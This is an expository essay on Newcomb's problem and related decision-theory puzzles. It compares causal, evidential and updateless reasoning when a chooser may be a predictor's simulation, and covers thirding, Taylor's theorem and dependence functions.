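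EDT recommends taking one box, because an agent who does so can expect to find the million. CDT recommends taking both, because the contents are already settled and both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque one. An updateless agent takes one box, because that is the best policy as judged before the prediction. On this description, the agent chooses only once, and the problem has little in common with the driver's.

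### The chooser who may be a simulation

In *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how a predictor could be so reliable. People can let a choice depend on any memory or passing thought. Aaronson imagines someone who recalls an annoying counsellor at summer camp, counts the letters in a few names, and takes one box because the total is odd. A predictor that can foresee this choice could foresee anything else that person does, so Aaronson calls the task "you-complete". He concludes that the predictor must run a simulation so detailed that it amounts to a second copy of the agent. The copy has the same thoughts and sees what look like the same boxes, so the agent cannot tell which of the two he is.

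The statistician Radford Neal had the same idea independently and published it in 2006 in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. He made explicit its main premise, functionalism, which is the view that anything that works the way a mind does has a mind, whether it consists of neurons or a running program.

If the simulated chooser counts as the same agent, Newcomb's problem involves absentmindedness. On his first visit to the information set, his choice determines whether the predictor fills the opaque box, and on the second it determines which boxes the real person carries away. Each course of events includes one visit of each kind, so thirding and halving both give him a probability of 1/2 of being the simulation. Suppose he is a causal agent who wants the real person to have the money. Taking one box instead of two then gains him

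1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500.

Unlike the driver, he doesn't need to know what he does on the other visit, because his two choices add separate amounts to the total, like the forgetful passenger's tickets. Taking one box is therefore his only CDT equilibrium. Any probability above 1 in 1,001 is enough, so it doesn't have to be as high as 1/2.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that under EDT, the advantage of taking one box is nearly $999,000 if the predictor hardly ever errs, about twice the causal figure. He explains that two choosers face the boxes, and each contributes $499,500. As with the driver, the EDT figure is the causal figure multiplied by the expected number of visits, which is 2 here.

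### A million dollars in plain sight

If both boxes are transparent, the problem has the same decision tree as the driver's. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent looking at a full box, and fills the real box only if the simulated agent takes that box alone. If the simulated agent takes both, the real agent finds an empty box and leaves with $1,000. Otherwise the real agent sees the million and faces the same choice again. He gets $1,001,000 if he takes both boxes and $1,000,000 if he takes only the full one.

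This problem has the same structure as a highway that pays 1 at the first exit, 1,001 at the second and 1,000 at the end, in thousands of dollars, where continuing corresponds to taking one box. A plan to continue with probability p has an expected payoff of 1 + 1,000p − p², which is highest at p = 1. On seeing the million, a causal thirder who expects to continue at the other intersection with probability q calculates that continuing is worth (1,000 − 2q)/(1 + q) more than exiting. This is always positive, so he takes one box, as an updateless agent would. A causal agent who was sure of being real would take both boxes.

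The same reasoning applies to counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays him $1,000,000, but only if it expects that he would have paid after tails. The agent hears that the coin landed tails. According to *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a LessWrong post, a causal agent should pay if he has a 50 per cent chance of being a simulation that the predictor runs after heads. His expected gain from paying is then 1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $499,950.

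One reader of the post objected that CDT cannot let a choice affect an earlier prediction. Neal answered that nothing here acts backwards in time. The simulated person decides before the predictor fills the box, the real person decides afterwards, and they can count as two people making two decisions. The agent doesn't know which of them he is. Neal compared the agent to someone who knows from family stories that he is descended from a famous person, but not whether he is the grandchild or the great-grandchild.

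### A predictor that is right three times in four

Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that fills the opaque box with probability 0.75 if the agent takes one box and 0.25 if he takes both. Taking one box is still the best policy, with an expected payoff of $750,000 against $251,000 for taking both. They model the predictor as tossing a fair coin. After heads it fills the box at random, and after tails it runs a simulation and acts on the result. The agent may then be in any of three positions, and thirding and halving no longer agree.

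| Position | Thirding | Halving | Effect of taking one box instead of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, after heads | 1/3 | 1/2 | −$1,000 |
| Real, after tails | 1/3 | 1/4 | −$1,000 |
| Simulated, after tails | 1/3 | 1/4 | +$1,000,000 |
| Expected gain | $332,667 | $249,250 | |

Both rules favour one box here, but only because the million is so large. If the opaque box could hold only $2,500, taking one box would still be the better policy, worth $1,875 against $1,625 for taking both. A causal thirder would still take one box, expecting to gain about $167 by doing so, but a causal halfer would expect to lose $125 that way and would take both.

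The halfer's choice also depends on how the predictor goes wrong. Neal mentions a predictor whose simulation is excellent but whose careless assistant sometimes fills the boxes wrongly. If the assistant errs a quarter of the time, the predictor is again right 75 per cent of the time. Every course of events now includes a simulation, so both rules give a probability of 1/2 to being in the simulation. With a prize of $2,500, the halfer now expects to gain $125 by taking one box, so he does. The predictor's accuracy and the value of each policy are the same as before, and only the halfer's choice has changed, because of the same fault that kept him from the driver's best plan.

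### Taylor's theorem

Jessica Taylor proved a general result about such agents in 2016, in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. In her model the world moves from state to state, partly by chance. In each state the agent makes an observation and acts on that observation alone, with no memory of earlier ones. The run stops at a final state, which has a payoff. States may recur any number of times, but the expected number of steps must be finite from every state under every policy. "Cartesian" means that the model separates the agent's choices from the rest of the world. To fit Newcomb's problem into the model, one has to identify the predictor's simulation as a copy of the agent.

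Taylor extends Piccione and Rubinstein's result from literal revisits to this setting, proving that a causal thirder has no reason to leave any planning-optimal policy. Her proof has the same structure as theirs. She shifts a little probability from one act to another after a given observation, then adds up the effect over all the states where the agent makes that observation, weighting each state by its expected number of visits. She leaves these thirding weights unnormalized so that they are also defined for observations that never occur.

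Taylor stresses that the condition is necessary but not sufficient. Newcomb's problem can itself go wrong for this reason if the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority. Let x be the probability of taking one box, drawn afresh each time. The expected payoff is

$1,000,000 × (3x² − 2x³) + $1,000 × (1 − x).

The expected payoff is highest when the agent takes both boxes about once in 6,000 times, which earns him eight cents more than always taking one. (Neal also finds that randomising may be best when a predictor runs several simulations.) But always taking both boxes is also an equilibrium. An agent who expects to take both boxes in every simulation and in reality knows that a single simulated vote for one box would be outvoted, so the only effect of taking one box would be to lose $1,000 if he is real. He therefore takes both boxes and gets $1,000, even though he accepts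 that he is probably a simulation.

### When the predictor does not run copies

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this approach extends to predictors, twins and other things that depend on the agent's policy without containing copies of him. They describe each thing by a *dependence function*, which maps the agent's policy to that thing's policy.

In the main example, Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must either cooperate by keeping silent or testify against the other. Theodora chooses twice, and a drug makes her forget the first choice before she makes the second. She counts as cooperating only if she keeps silent both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate and 2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, Dorothea gets 5 if she testified and 0 if she kept silent. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability x, Theodora will keep silent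 on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2x² − (4/3)x³.

This can be true without any copy of Dorothea existing, but a machine that ran copies would behave in the same way. On each occasion it would simulate Dorothea three times, then follow the majority with probability 5/6 and do the opposite with probability 1/6. Two occasions give six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so a thirder gives probability 1/7 to being the real one. She then has three equilibria, at x = 0, 0.36 and 0.88. Judged in advance, they are worth about 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19 respectively, so they include both the best policy, x = 0.88, and the worst, x = 0.36.

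An exact model of this kind exists only if the dependence function can be written as a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's acts, with no negative coefficients. The function 4x(1 − x) fails this test. It describes a predictor that is certain to act if the agent tosses a fair coin and certain not to if he always does the same thing. A predictor that only sees samples cannot behave like this, because a fair coin may give the same result in every sample, however many it takes, and the predictor would then have to refrain.

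Where no exact model exists, a continuous dependence function still allows approximate ones. The predictor draws many samples and responds to the observed frequencies as if they were the policy. As the number of samples increases, some series of equilibria approaches the best policies of the original problem. This doesn't by itself single out the best policies, because equilibria of artificially wiggly approximations can approach almost any policy. However, some series of equilibria approaches the best policies whichever series of approximations one uses.

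If the dependence function is differentiable, Cooper and colleagues do not need the simulations. Under *generalised generalised thirding*, the agent weights each thing that depends on him by how often it acts, as in ordinary thirding, and by a number that reflects how strongly its behaviour responds to changes in his policy. A second rule translates his act into a change in what that thing does. They prove that a causal agent with these beliefs is content with exactly those policies that meet the first-order conditions for maximising the planning payoff, which the best policy always meets.

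These beliefs are not unique. In a second version of the twins' story, medication sometimes makes Dorothea choose at random, and the best policy is always to cooperate. One model assigns probability 1/3 to her being herself, and another choice of weights gives 1/6. She should cooperate under either assignment, and her evidence favours neither. Since the probability can halve without any change in her evidence, it looks more like a convenient way of calculating slopes than an estimate of where she is.

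### Limits

Some discontinuous predictors create problems that no adjustment of belief can solve. Cooper and colleagues describe an agent with a bottle of wine, which a predictor has poisoned if it foresaw any chance that he would drink. Good wine is worth 1 to him, poisoned wine −100 and abstaining 0, so the best policy is never to drink. Suppose he expects to follow it. If he is the prediction, his choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink. If he is the real agent, the wine is safe and he would rather drink it. He therefore wants to drink as long as he gives some probability to being the real agent and none to situations that his policy rules out.

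The jump at zero causes the trouble. If the predictor ran one simulation and poisoned the wine only when the simulated agent drank, the best policy would be to drink with probability 1/202, and a causal thirder could settle on it.

The other limit concerns how the copies randomise. In another of their problems, an agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. The predictor has simulated him and put $3 in the box that the simulation did not take, or in a random box if it took neither. If the agent and the simulation toss separate coins, choosing a box at random gains him 50 cents on average, and CDT recommends it. If both must use the same toss, they always pick the same box, and he does best to take neither. But if he expects to take neither, paying $1 for a box gives the real agent an even chance of $3, so he wants one. Cooper and colleagues show that he never prefers to abstain,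 whatever he believes about what he will do. The driver has the same problem if he has no coin, or if his randomising device repeats its first result.

### From the driver to a predictor

The driver's problem also has a Newcomb-like version. A driver who forgets every intersection can't learn the rules of his situation by repeating the trip, so suppose he has a small chance ε of remembering each intersection and always remembers where he ended up. From his point of view, this is equivalent to a problem with a predictor. On a fraction ε of trips, he makes the first choice and the predictor makes the second by simulating him. On another fraction ε they swap roles, and on the rest the predictor makes both choices. Judged in advance, a policy is still worth 4p − 3p².

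A causal driver who is sure that he is real still arrives at p = 2/3 in this version. He is present at the first intersection on a share ε of trips and at the second on a share εq, the same ratio that thirding uses. But this result depends on his making the same share of the first choices as of the second choices himself. If his share of the first choices were twice his share of the second, he would settle on 8/9, which is worth 1.19 instead of 4/3. To get back to 2/3, he has to allow that he may be one of the simulations. Someone with his thoughts, real or simulated, makes the first choice on every trip and the second on a share q of trips.

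### Could he be the prediction?

Whether a causal agent in Newcomb's problem has good reason to take one box thus depends on the predictor. Neal now holds that CDT gives the right answer in every version, though that answer varies. A predictor can be fairly accurate by using statistical patterns, without any simulation. Neal imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in their churches, books, food and perhaps their way of reasoning about boxes. A predictor with access to library loans or bowling scores might be right 80 per cent of the time. EDT recommends taking one box whenever the accuracy is above 50.05 per cent, but Neal thinks the agent should take both in this case.

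To support this, he describes an impersonal version in which the predictor samples the population and fills everyone's opaque box or nobody's, depending on what most people choose. Those who take both boxes then always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. People who take one box expect to be rich only because they see their choice as evidence of what most people choose.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with the prediction even if the predictor does not literally simulate him, because being a certain agent may depend only on behaving or functioning like him. With an 80 per cent predictor, the coin-tossing model would include a simulation in 60 per cent of cases, and a thirder would give probability 3/8 to being the prediction. But if the agent knows that the predictor works from bowling scores, it is very hard for him to believe that he might be the prediction,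 because he is looking at two boxes and thinking about them, which a table of bowling scores does not do.

He might also see something that the prediction leaves out. Cooper and colleagues point out that if twins wear shoes of different colours, an agent who considers only positions where he would see his own shoes may be unable to justify the best policy. They therefore let him assign probability to being something whose observations are quite different from his own. This works mathematically, but it gives up the ordinary idea that what one sees is evidence of where one is. The driver doesn't have this problem, because his two intersections look the same to him.

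The argument is stronger for a nearly perfect predictor. Neal thinks only a detailed simulation could predict human choices with an accuracy like 99.99 per cent, though he doubts that such a simulation is possible. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person's physical state, and some people's choices may depend on details too fine to measure. An ordinary computer program is easy to copy, but Neal regards this as a different problem, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs make two conscious beings or one. An agent in one of Tewolde and colleagues' simulation problems has an ordinary reason to think it may be in a test.

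The argument works only if an agent who may well be a simulation cares about the real person's money. An agent who cared only about himself would gain nothing from either choice if he were simulated, so he should choose as if he were real and take both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre and perhaps incoherent, because someone who cared only about his exact present self would have no reason to care about his own future. But people usually care about their future selves because they expect to become them, and the simulation will not become the real agent. The argument is stronger if the agent had planned to give the money to charity, a case Neal mentioned in 2006. The absent-minded driver problem needs no such assumption, because the driver at either intersection will live with the result.

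One of Aaronson's readers doubted that a reliable predictor needs a full simulation, since only a small part of the brain may matter for this choice. He added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could check whether a person knew and accepted it. It would then not simulate that person, who would do better to take both boxes.
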